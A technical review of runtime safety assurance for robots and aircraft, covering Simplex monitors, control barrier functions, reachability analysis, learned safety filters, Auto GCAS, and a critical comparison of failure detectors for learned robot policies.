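For some robots, a verified backup is as hard to build as a verified policy. For example, a good evasive manoeuvre for several robots at once may itself come from a neural network or a numerical optimiser. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup beforehand. Its monitor instead checks each backup plan just before the robot might need it.

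The monitor always stores one plan that it has checked. The plan is a list of commands that ends in something the robot can do forever, such as standing still or, for an aircraft, flying in a circle. When the policy proposes a command, the backup planner builds a new plan that starts with that command, and the monitor simulates it to the end. If the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored one and the policy's command goes ahead. If the new plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the robot carries out the next command of the stored plan. The robot therefore always has a checked plan, even when the policy and the planner are both wrong. The proof holds only if the robot begins with a safe plan, which is easy to provide when it starts at rest.

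A monitor that rejects every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues separately proved that the policy keeps control if all its commands are recoverable, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

In one simulation of Black-Box Simplex, twelve robots crossed a circle at the same time with a minimum permitted separation of 1.7 units. The monitor rejected a plan ten times, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units. In another simulation, neural networks designed to keep two aircraft from colliding steered three F-16s, and two of the jets passed 175 feet apart. With Black-Box Simplex and a 1,500-foot limit, the jets stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With four jets, the networks alone were safe but kept the jets at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and so make smaller detours.

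The closest two of fifteen jets came within 1,500.5 feet of each other, which satisfies the theorem, but a position error of one foot could have broken the limit. The monitor can allow for such errors by calculating every state the robots might reach instead of a single path, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven simple robots. Jets take more computation. The simulator ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating fifteen of them 30 seconds ahead, one after another, would take about 8 seconds, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. If the monitor runs out of time, the jets are still safe, but they follow the stored plan instead of the policy's commands.

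### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either accepts the policy's command or replaces it. A safety filter instead changes the command as little as possible. It is usually built with a control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin.

For the robot and the pedestrian, a command given now takes effect in 0.2 seconds. Let *g* be the predicted gap at that moment, assuming that the person keeps approaching at 1.6 m/s, and let *v* be the robot's speed. Braking to a halt takes *v*/2 seconds, during which the robot covers *v*²/4 metres and the person covers 0.8*v*. The room left over is

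*h* = *g* − *v*²/4 − 0.8*v*.

If *h* is positive, the robot can stop with space to spare. If *h* is zero, the robot must brake fully now, and if *h* is negative, even full braking will not stop it in time.

In general, a control barrier function is a function *h* of the robot's state with two properties. Every state with *h* ≥ 0 obeys the safety rule, and in each of those states the robot has at least one command within its physical limits that satisfies

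d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of *h* that are zero at zero.) The condition limits how fast the room for error may shrink. When *h* is large, it may shrink quickly. When *h* reaches zero, it may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the policy's.

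Let *a* be the robot's acceleration. The gap closes at *v* + 1.6 metres per second, so d*h*/d*t* = −(*v* + 1.6)(1 + *a*/2). Full braking, *a* = −2, makes this zero, which means that the moving robot always has a permitted command. Rearranging the condition gives the filter's rule:

*a* ≤ 2γ*h*/(*v* + 1.6) − 2.

The table shows what the filter does at various distances if the policy wants to keep driving at 1.5 m/s.

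| Gap when the filter acts | Braking with γ = 1 per second | Braking with γ = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | none | none |
| 4 m | 0.96 m/s² | none |
| 3 m | 1.60 m/s² | 0.01 m/s² |
| 2.7 m | 1.80 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| 2.4 m | 1.99 m/s² | 1.94 m/s² |

With γ = 1, the filter starts to brake gently at about 5.5 metres. With γ = 5, it does not intervene until 3 metres and then brakes hard. Raising γ further brings it closer to a Simplex switch, which would do nothing until 2.4 metres and then brake fully. The proof holds for all of these, so designers can choose γ by how much interference and jerkiness they will accept.

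The gap alone would not work as a barrier function because its rate of change depends on the robot's speed but not directly on its acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Including the stopping distance solves this problem.

The proof also guarantees only that, with the filter, the robot will be standing still if it and a person touch. It doesn't rule out contact, because a person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped.

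### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The barrier function took a few lines of algebra because the robot moves along a line and can only speed up or brake. For a robot that can also steer, the best way to avoid a collision is less obvious. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds it by calculation. The designers supply a function ℓ that is negative in every failure state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with overlap counted as negative. The method then calculates, for every state *x*, the smallest value that ℓ will take if the robot does its best from there on:

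*V*(*x*) = min{ ℓ(*x*), max over *a* of *V*(next state after action *a*) }.

A computer starts with *V* = ℓ on a grid of states and applies this formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. If *V* is negative, no sequence of commands can prevent a failure. The states with *V* ≥ 0 therefore form the largest safe set, and a filter that switches to the best action at the set's boundary interferes as little as possible. In the stopping example, the best action is to brake fully. If the calculation ends when the robot stops, the gap is smallest at that moment, so *V* equals the *h* above.

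Grids become impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 values per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 grid points. The five-variable car model in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) would need 10 billion, and an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸. Wang and colleagues recommend grids only for systems with few variables and a known equation of motion. For larger systems they recommend neural networks that approximate *V* or *h*, but the designer then has to check separately that the approximation is still a valid certificate.

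| Method | What may be untrusted | Needless interventions | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a precomputed region | The policy | Often many, because the region is smaller than the true safe set | Little while the robot runs |
| Black-Box Simplex | The policy and the backup planner | Few if the planner is good | A simulation at every step |
| Control barrier function | The policy | Depends on the choice of *h* and γ | A small optimisation at every step |
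| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid | The policy | The fewest possible | Little while the robot runs, but enormous beforehand for complex robots |

Researchers disagree about how smoothly these filters act. Hobbs and colleagues recommend barrier functions because switching between two controllers produces chatter, a rapid alternation that wears out motors. Jäger and colleagues say barrier functions have the same problem, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. Both can be right, because the correction varies smoothly in the mathematical model but a real filter receives noisy measurements. Jäger and colleagues add that the optimisation is quick only if the robot's motion depends linearly on its commands. For other robots, it is hard to guarantee that the optimisation will finish in time.

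### Testing the assumptions

All these proofs start from the robot's state, which has to be measured. If a camera system places the person 0.3 metres too far away and the robot brakes at the last permitted moment, it will still be moving at 0.34 m/s on contact. If the designers know that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres, they can add that distance to the required gap. But the person's position often comes from a learned detector with no known maximum error, and no margin helps if the detector misses the person altogether. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors pass directly into the description of the world that monitors rely on.

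In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, NASA researchers Brat and Pai (2023) recommend that the monitor check that its inputs are valid, and that whatever makes the main system fail should not also disable the monitor. A robot whose filter and policy share one camera does not meet that standard. Its proof would show only that the filter responds correctly to the camera system's output, not that the robot is safe.

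The proofs also need a correct model of how the robot and the people around it move. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², the required gap rises from 2.4 to 4.1 metres. If the person runs at 3 m/s on a dry floor, the gap rises to 3.7 metres. A designer can assume both a wet floor and a running person, but then the robot must start braking 6.5 metres from anybody, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move.

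The induction also works only if the robot starts in the safe set. A person who steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres away puts the robot outside the set at once. To prevent this, the robot can drive as if somebody were behind every shelf. In the example, a robot that can see only 2 metres ahead should go no faster than 1.27 m/s, and one that can see only 1 metre should go no faster than 0.59 m/s. Driving this way takes some extra time but restores the proof.

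Designers can easily write down a rule about distance, but nobody has a formula for which movements will spill a bag of sweets or scald a hand. In those cases, they cannot define the constraint set, let alone the safe set within it.

Finally, the backup needs a safe state that it can reach and maintain. A wheeled robot can stand still, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so designers have it fly in a circle while it waits. For a humanoid that falls when it loses power, a verified backup would have to include balance control. Brat and Pai recommend verifying the backup from any state in which the monitor might call on it, which is far more demanding than showing that it usually works.

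### Filters learned from images

Since 2025, researchers have tried to build filters for dangers that nobody can write down. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling Skittles as it picked up an open bag. They used a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (a latent state) and predicts how a given action will change those numbers.

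People labelled images as safe or as failures, and a classifier, serving as ℓ, learned to recognise failures from the latent state. The researchers then estimated *V* with reinforcement learning, using the world model's predictions in place of equations of motion. The resulting filter can react before anything spills, which matters because a yank on the bag may already have made a spill unavoidable. People operating the arm by remote control could grasp and move the bag freely, and the filter corrected only the motions that would cause a spill. Compared with a policy trained by imitation alone, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6%.

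That reduction is useful, but more than a third of the failures remain. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly optimised filter would give an assurance only with respect to its training data. The guarantee covers the model's predictions, so it does not extend to a bag that behaves differently from those in the data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how the world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in unfamiliar situations, which leads the filter to allow even kinds of failure that were in its training data. *AnySafe* (2025) makes such filters more flexible by letting a user specify the outcome to avoid by providing an image while the robot is in use, but its filter depends on a world model in the same way.

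The latent state may also omit the detail that matters. World models learn to predict, so they may give nearly the same latent state to two scenes that differ only in the position of a small obstacle. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sorts recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar commands. If a cell contains 90 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the 10 only by refusing all 100. The share of safe actions in such mixed cells is therefore the minimum share the filter must refuse to block every recorded unsafe action. A classifier that reads the latent state directly can do better within a cell, but not when two scenes have identical latent states.

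Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use the safety labels: training a classifier on top of the finished world model, training the world model itself, and training a separate network that reads the camera image only to judge safety. In a visual navigation task, the separate network refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. It can recover details that the world model drops, as long as the camera captured them.

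Conformal calibration sets the filter's threshold and guarantees only a bound on its miss rate, whereas a barrier function rules out every unsafe command if its assumptions hold. The bound covers one step at a time and assumes a backup that works whenever the filter refuses a command.

### Filters that push a policy off course

A filter can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites several projects that attach barrier-function filters to VLAs. When such a filter moves the arm to avoid a hand, the camera shows a scene that was not in the policy's demonstrations, and the policy may not recover. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the safe command closest to the policy's command may also keep the robot stuck against an obstacle.

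*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that changes only the robot's speed, which keeps the robot on its planned path and avoids presenting the policy with an unfamiliar scene. The filter works with diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of movements at a time by gradually refining random noise. It turns each sequence into a smooth path. Up to a thousand times a second, it calculates the space the robot could occupy if it continued for one more step and then braked along the path, and the space a nearby person could reach in the same time. If these spaces do not overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise, it carries out the braking motion that passed the previous check, much as in Black-Box Simplex. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs when the arm is slow or stationary resemble those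 it was trained on.

In three simulated tasks with an object moving across the table, the arm succeeded in about 70% of attempts with this filter, the same as when the researchers disabled the braking. With a barrier-function filter, it succeeded in 4%. On a physical arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the workspace, the success rates were closer, at 80% and 43%. These results are strong evidence that a filter should suit the policy it corrects, but weaker evidence against barrier functions themselves, because the policies had trained only on demonstrations without any filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) keeps the filter and trains the policy on more varied demonstrations, which cover more of the situations a filter may push it into. The route-guided method keeps the barrier condition as a strict limit and adds a preference for commands that lead around the obstacle. Neither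 change weakens the safety proof, but the route-guided filter no longer chooses the command closest to the policy's.

Braking along the path keeps a worst-case guarantee, unlike the filters learned from images. The guarantee assumes known limits on measurement error and on how fast people move. In the tests, the physical robot violated no safety constraints with the filter, while the same policies without it violated constraints in every run and for 56% of the time on average.

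What the robot loses is the ability to get out of the way. It cannot dodge a falling box, and if something blocks its path permanently, it stops and stays there. For tasks such as taking a block from somebody's hand, where contact is part of the job, the guarantee is also weaker: the robot may touch the person, but only with limited energy. The limit was 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a hand that the robot could clamp, and 0.001 for a fork near the face. (The researchers used a printed face for the measured feeding trials and a real person only for a demonstration.)

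### Auto GCAS

The best-known runtime assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against human error, with the pilot in place of the untrusted controller. It has flown on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the recorded warnings, "altitude" and then "pull up", or to the instructor, who shouted over the radio three times. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

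The system works like a Simplex monitor that simulates its backup. It continually predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. The system takes over when the path touches the buffer and returns control as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, if the jet is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if a component it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when there is no collision to avoid, would probably make pilots switch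 the system off.

The requirement "do not interfere" had to be turned into a measurable limit. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time than that is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This rule limits the lead time, which most alarm designers try to lengthen. It is possible only because the backup acts immediately and its performance is well known.

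The proof's assumptions hold unusually well for Auto GCAS. The ground doesn't move, maps show where it is, the jet measures its own position without interpreting a camera image, and one practised manoeuvre works in nearly every case. A household robot has none of these advantages, so the success of Auto GCAS is good evidence for the architecture but not for a version that depends on a learned detector.

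An undated set of NASA slides, Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, credits the system with saving nine lives. The manufacturer's count has since risen to 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (some F-16s have two seats), according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*. The company gave the same figures as a minimum when it announced a contract to equip Israeli F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

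Counting an event as a save means judging that the jet would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious. But the published totals omit flight hours, false fly-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent, so nobody can calculate a miss rate or a false-alarm rate from them.

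## Experiments on detecting failure in learned robot policies

Researchers look for signs that a learned policy may be about to fail, such as plans that contradict each other or camera images unlike those it was trained on. They rely on these signs because they can't calculate in advance that a robot arm will fail to tie a knot, as Auto GCAS can for a crash. To test a monitor, they run the policy many times and count how many failed episodes, and how many successful ones, set off the alarm.

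Most of these policies plan in overlapping chunks. For example, an arm might plan its next 16 movements, make the first 8, and then plan another 16 from a new camera image. The last 8 movements of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments, so a monitor can compare them.

An episode usually counts as a failure if the robot hasn't finished its task when a time limit expires. Many papers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. An alarm that always sounds, or never does, scores 0.5.

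### Contradictory plans and stalled progress

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Agia, Sinha and colleagues distinguish erratic failures from calm ones. An erratic robot may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right until it crashes into the obstacle. A calm one may stand still or put an object in the wrong place without hesitation. Their monitor, Sentinel, runs a separate detector for each kind of failure.

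The detector for erratic behaviour works as follows.

1. Each time the policy plans, the detector draws a whole batch of possible plans from it.
2. It measures the statistical distance between this batch and the previous one over the moments that both cover.
3. It adds this distance to a running total.
4. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold that about 95% of successful episodes stayed below.

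The batch is necessary because a good policy may have two acceptable routes. Two single plans could differ only because one went left and the other right, but two batches from a consistent policy contain both routes in similar proportions.

The second detector is a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is still making progress, given the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds on average to reply. They accept this delay because they consider a stalled robot less urgent than an erratic one. That is reasonable when an arm has stalled above a table, but not when it is pressing on somebody.

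In a simulation of two mobile robots closing a box, the plan comparison caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful episodes. In simulations where the robots mostly stalled or drifted, it caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

Römer and colleagues point out that adding up the distances can make the alarm work as a timer. Suppose that every planning step adds one point, successful episodes end after 20 steps, and failed ones run to the limit of 40. The threshold would be about 20, and the alarm would go off at step 21 of every failed episode, even if its plans were as consistent as those in a successful one. Römer and colleagues found that running totals did much better on tasks where failures last far longer than successes, and that the alarms came late.

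### Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions

A policy can often handle a scene it has never encountered. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the simulated box, monitors that scored only how much the images differed from earlier ones raised an alarm on every successful run. FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues built, therefore raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain.

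FIPER scores unfamiliarity with two small neural networks that take the policy's encoding of the camera image as input. One has random weights that never change. The other learns from successful episodes only to reproduce the first one's outputs. It does this well for images like those in its training data and badly for others, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the score.

FIPER scores uncertainty by drawing a batch of plans and calculating their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they scatter. Variance would be misleading because it is high when half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though either route would work.

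Over three simulated and two physical tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, and its alarms came 30% of the way to the time limit. These figures come from a type of threshold that has no conformal guarantee. It caught 91% of failures and gave false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Two types that have a guarantee caught fewer failures (72% and 59%) but also gave fewer false alarms (16% and 13%).

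Even 13% is above the targets of 1% to 10%, probably because many test episodes took place in altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also picked the threshold type and the window length that did best on these same tests, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

### The policy's internal features

Sampling a batch of plans is slow for a large VLA. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that two such models took 1.5 and 2.2 times as long to produce ten plans as to produce one. Their monitor, also called SAFE, needs only one plan and adds less than a millisecond.

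SAFE is a small network that learns to compute a failure score from a VLA's internal features, the long list of numbers that the VLA computes just before it outputs an action. When Gu and colleagues plotted these features for one VLA, the features of failing episodes from different tasks moved into the same region. SAFE trains on successful and failed episodes from many tasks, and a person needs to label only how each episode ended.

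The researchers tested SAFE on four combinations of policy and simulator, holding some tasks back from training. The simpler version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unfamiliar ones, where it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The small drop is evidence that the features contain a general sign of failure and not only signs specific to each task, though these scores mean that the general sign is far from clear.

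One weakness of SAFE is that its training labels every step of a failed episode as a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* gives the example of a robot that picks up a carrot correctly and goes wrong only when putting it in a bowl. Labelling the pick-up as a failure trains the monitor to classify correct movements as failures.

The Hide-and-Seek monitor also learns from whole-episode labels, but it has to find the bad steps itself. Its first training rule compares the highest score *s* in a failed episode with the highest in a successful one. The penalty is

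max(0, *m* − max *s* in the failure + max *s* in the success),

which is zero only if the failure's peak is higher by at least the margin *m*. The rule doesn't specify where the peak should be. A second rule finds the step in each failed episode where the score jumps most, and requires the average score after that step to exceed the average before it. Training the same kind of network with a uniform label on every step gave a balanced accuracy about 19 percentage points lower.

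With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on unfamiliar ones. With a different VLA on another benchmark, VLABench, it fell from 0.86 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar ones. These figures are averages over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are high for a robot that does the same job all day.

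The researchers also asked a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the video as it came in. It scored 0.71 on LIBERO-10, against 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek, and took 2.3 seconds per judgement, against a millisecond for Hide-and-Seek. The test counts a single judgement of failure at any point as an alarm, which gives the model many chances to raise a false one and may explain part of the gap in scores.

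### The actions alone

Some developers keep their policies' internal features secret. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the actions the policy sends to the robot. Its monitor calculates two numbers from each new plan. One is the mean squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap. The other is the overall size of the planned actions, which often grows before a failure as the robot makes exaggerated corrections. A small network with a memory combines these numbers with the elapsed time and an encoding of the written task, and outputs a probability of failure. Like SAFE, the monitor needs failed episodes for training.

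Huang and colleagues focus on early detection, so they calculate AUROC from only the first quarter of each episode. AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 on familiar tasks across five combinations of policy and simulated tasks. They also tested unfamiliar tasks in four of those combinations, where AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76.

Detection gets much easier later in the episode. In a separate test with OpenVLA on unfamiliar tasks, AUROC was 0.73 after a quarter of the episode, 0.81 after half and 0.99 at the end. Some of this improvement may come from the elapsed time, which the network receives as a share of the time limit, because a robot still working near the limit has probably failed. An AUROC of 0.99 at that point has little practical value, since the time limit would soon reveal the failure anyway.

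The monitor also depends on the task description. When the researchers gave it a description from an unrelated category, AUROC on coffee-making tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

### Detection without failed examples

Collecting failures is expensive and can be dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for large vision-language-action models (VLAs) that needs no failed episodes. It combines the model's internal features with a comparison of its plans, without requiring a batch of plans.

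The first of their two scores measures how far the current features *f* are from their average μ in the training data:

*d*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ),

where the matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary. A given deviation counts for more in a direction where the features hardly ever vary. The monitor calculates this distance separately for each movement in the plan and takes the largest. Because these VLAs build a plan out of random noise, which also changes the features, the monitor uses the same noise every time.

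The second score is the disagreement between the old plan and the new one, divided by how far the plan moves the hand. A one-centimetre difference matters more when the robot is inserting a plug than when it is swinging its arm across a table. Each new value gets a weight of only 10% in a moving average, because a robot can replan once or twice and still succeed. The alarm goes off if either score crosses its threshold. Computing both scores adds 1% to 2% to the VLA's planning time.

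Plan comparison works well when a failing robot moves erratically, and feature distance works better when it keeps repeating the same failed grasp. Combining the two scores doesn't always help. On a physical kitchen task with the VLA π0.5, adding feature distance to plan comparison reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.99 to 0.74. This measure combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of failures caught, and 1 is perfect.

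Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor can miss failures in which both the features and the plans look normal, such as when a robot stops smoothly or does not follow its instruction. They write that nobody should rely on the monitor alone for safety around people.

### Tests on physical robots

All six groups also tested their monitors on recordings from physical robots. The table shows the results, but they don't indicate which monitor is best because the robots, tasks and measures differ.

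| Monitor | Trains on failures | Physical test | Detection | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | No | Mobile robot pushing a chair, 20 episodes | 10 of 10 failures | 1 of 10 successes | 9.6 seconds after the start |
| FIPER | No | Folding a rope; pushing a chair (Sentinel's recordings) | Balanced accuracy 0.85; 0.96 | Targets of 1% to 10% | 33%; 27% of the time limit |
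| SAFE | Yes | Arm with 13 tasks (3 unfamiliar), 780 episodes | Highest AUROC of the monitors compared | Depends on the chosen target | After the robot froze or dropped the object, in two examples |
| Hide-and-Seek | Yes | Arm with two sets of tasks | Balanced accuracy 0.97 and 0.97 on familiar tasks, 0.91 and 0.97 on unfamiliar ones | Targets of 15% to 25% | About a fifth to a quarter of the way through |
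| ActProbe | Yes | Humanoid with two unfamiliar tasks, 24 episodes | Right in 11 of 24 episodes | Target of 15% | Replayed afterwards |
| VLA-FAIL | No | Six tasks with two VLAs, about 80 episodes per policy | Area under precision-recall curve 0.63 to 1.00 | Scores cover all thresholds | 0.08 to 0.49 (0 is the start, 1 is no alarm before the end) |

Some of these samples are very small. At 95% confidence, catching ten failures out of ten is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 74%, and one false alarm in ten successful runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

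In the humanoid test, ActProbe was right in only 11 of 24 episodes, which is a poor result. An alarm that always sounds is right in every failure, and one that never sounds is right in every success, so one of the two must be right in at least 12 episodes. The likely cause of ActProbe's low score is its threshold, which the researchers calibrated entirely in simulation. Huang and colleagues present the test as evidence that ActProbe transfers from simulation to a physical robot, since it did better than SAFE, which was right in 5 episodes, and a version of Sentinel's plan comparison, which was right in 1.

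The same monitor can also do well with one policy and badly with another. In tests by Seligmann and colleagues on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to simulated tasks, Sentinel's plan comparison had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00 when monitoring one VLA and 0.45 when monitoring another. Their own monitor scored 0.94 and 0.72. These scores depend partly on how often the policy fails, but that can't explain why the monitors' ranking reversed. A company would therefore have to test a monitor with its own policy, and probably again after retraining.

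The times in the last column are all measured from the start of the episode, so none of them is a lead time. Seligmann and colleagues deliberately avoid marking a moment of failure, because a robot may drop a block and pick it up again, which makes the choice of moment arbitrary. Gu and colleagues come closer to measuring lead time. They marked by hand when each failure happened or a person should have stepped in, and found that SAFE could sometimes raise the alarm before then. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them.

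### A high AUROC with frequent warnings

Mahato and Ren studied early warning more directly. They ran OpenVLA on five tasks from LIBERO-10, with 20 episodes of each. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with undisturbed images, but in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

At every step, the researchers recorded the activations in one of the model's 32 layers. They then trained a probe, a logistic regression, to identify the last steps before a failure. On failed episodes with covered images, the best probe separated the final 15 steps or so from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method, which measured how much the actions changed when the image shifted slightly, scored 0.496, no better than chance. But with undisturbed images, the same probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode.

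Both results can be true because they measure different things. The AUROC compares steps *within failed episodes*, so it measures whether the probe can detect when a failing robot is close to failure, not whether it can distinguish a failing robot from a successful one.

The number of warnings also depends heavily on the threshold. Mahato and Ren set it at the 95th percentile of the scores in the undisturbed episodes themselves, so 5% of those steps had to exceed it however good the probe was. Warnings lasted three steps and were active 2.63% of the time, which implies that an episode had about 380 steps, with about 19 above the threshold. Each warning required two high scores in a row and was followed by a pause, so the 19 steps produced about three warnings.

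The steps just before a failure are also rare. In a failed episode of 400 steps, only about 16 fall in the target window. If the probe's scores follow bell curves, a probe with an AUROC of 0.972 that flags 5% of the other steps catches about 14 of the 16 but also flags 19 others. More than half of the flags are false alarms, even in an episode that fails.

Some of the 3.32 warnings may have been correct, because 43 of the 100 undisturbed episodes ended in failure. Mahato and Ren don't report warnings separately for successes and failures, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the average. The same average could come from about eight warnings per failure and none per success, or from one per failure and about five per success. But some flagged steps must have been premature or wrong, because the threshold flagged 5% of steps and, with 43 failures, only about 1.8% of steps came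 just before a failure. The robot also stood still during each warning in these runs, which could have changed how an episode ended.

A more serious problem with the AUROC of 0.972 is that Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on separate runs with the same five tasks, starting positions and random seed. The black rectangle also followed the same pattern in both. A test episode could therefore be nearly a copy of a training episode, and the probe could score well by matching a familiar scene to the point where the training episode failed. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and describe the result as separating past data, not predicting new failures.

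The failure times are also uncertain. Software set the failure time to the moment when the robot dropped an object, gripped the wrong one or stopped making progress, and otherwise to the time limit. Nobody checked these times by hand. When the time limit counts as the moment of failure, a probe can do well just by detecting that the episode has gone on for long.

The probe did worse on a harder test, with an AUROC of 0.689 on failed episodes with a shifted camera image, without retraining. This is above chance, so the probe was not merely detecting the black rectangle, though the tasks and starting positions were still the same. The researchers also altered the colours and recorded no failures in 100 episodes. That is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on undisturbed images, and suggests that the runs differed in something besides the images or that the software recorded failures inconsistently.

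The lead times should also be interpreted cautiously. With covered images, the best probe's warnings had an average lead time of 182 steps, but the probe had learned to identify only the last 20 steps before a failure, and it gave about ten warnings per episode. A warning 182 steps ahead is therefore more likely to be a false alarm than a prediction.

The study is good evidence that OpenVLA's activations contain information related to failure. Mahato and Ren say that to show an alarm could use this information, researchers would need new starting positions and seeds, failure times checked by a person, and separate undisturbed episodes for setting the threshold.

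### Task failure and danger

All of these experiments score monitors by whether the robot finished its task, not by whether anyone was in danger. An arm that brushes past someone's face still counts as succeeding if it then puts the cup in the right place, while one that misses the cup and waits counts as failing even though it did no harm.

This affects what the monitors learn as well as how researchers score them. If Hide-and-Seek's training data includes the episode with the near miss, the episode counts as a success, and the first training rule lowers its highest score, which may well belong to the moment beside the face. Monitors that calibrate on successful episodes have a similar problem, because a high score at that moment raises the threshold. In both cases, the monitor becomes less likely to sound the alarm the next time a similar danger occurs.

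These signals are better suited to detecting confusion than danger. A robot could pour hot water onto someone's hand while its plans stay consistent and its features look normal, and Seligmann and colleagues say their monitor can miss calm failures of this kind. Erratic movement is sometimes dangerous, since a robot that jerks about may hit somebody, but the share of failed tasks that a monitor detects doesn't measure how often this happens.

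Most of the experiments also don't measure what happens after the alarm, although the alarm's value depends on it. Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and a monitor catches 90 of the failures early enough to intervene. If the fallback rescues half of them, it saves 45 episodes. With a 15% false-alarm rate, the monitor also interrupts 135 of the 900 successes. If a third of those fail because of the interruption, the robot loses 45 episodes and ends up with no more successes than it would have had without the alarm, even though the monitor's balanced accuracy is about 0.88.

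Huang and colleagues measured the effect of acting on an alarm, but only in simulated training. They used ActProbe to abandon practice episodes that were heading for failure and start new ones. The policy reached the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps, partly because this setup also restarted immediately after each success. Abandoning an episode has almost no consequences in a simulator, but a physical robot may be holding a pan when it has to stop. Mahato and Ren tried three responses to a warning (standing still, repeating the last action and ending the episode) but say that none of them is a way to recover.

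The clearest exceptions come from research on safety filters, whose purpose is to intervene. Nakamura and colleagues counted the safety failures their filter prevented. Tests of the filter that brakes along the planned path measured violations of safety limits near a person and task success after slowing down, both of which are missing here.

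## Tests of whether AI models recognise physical danger

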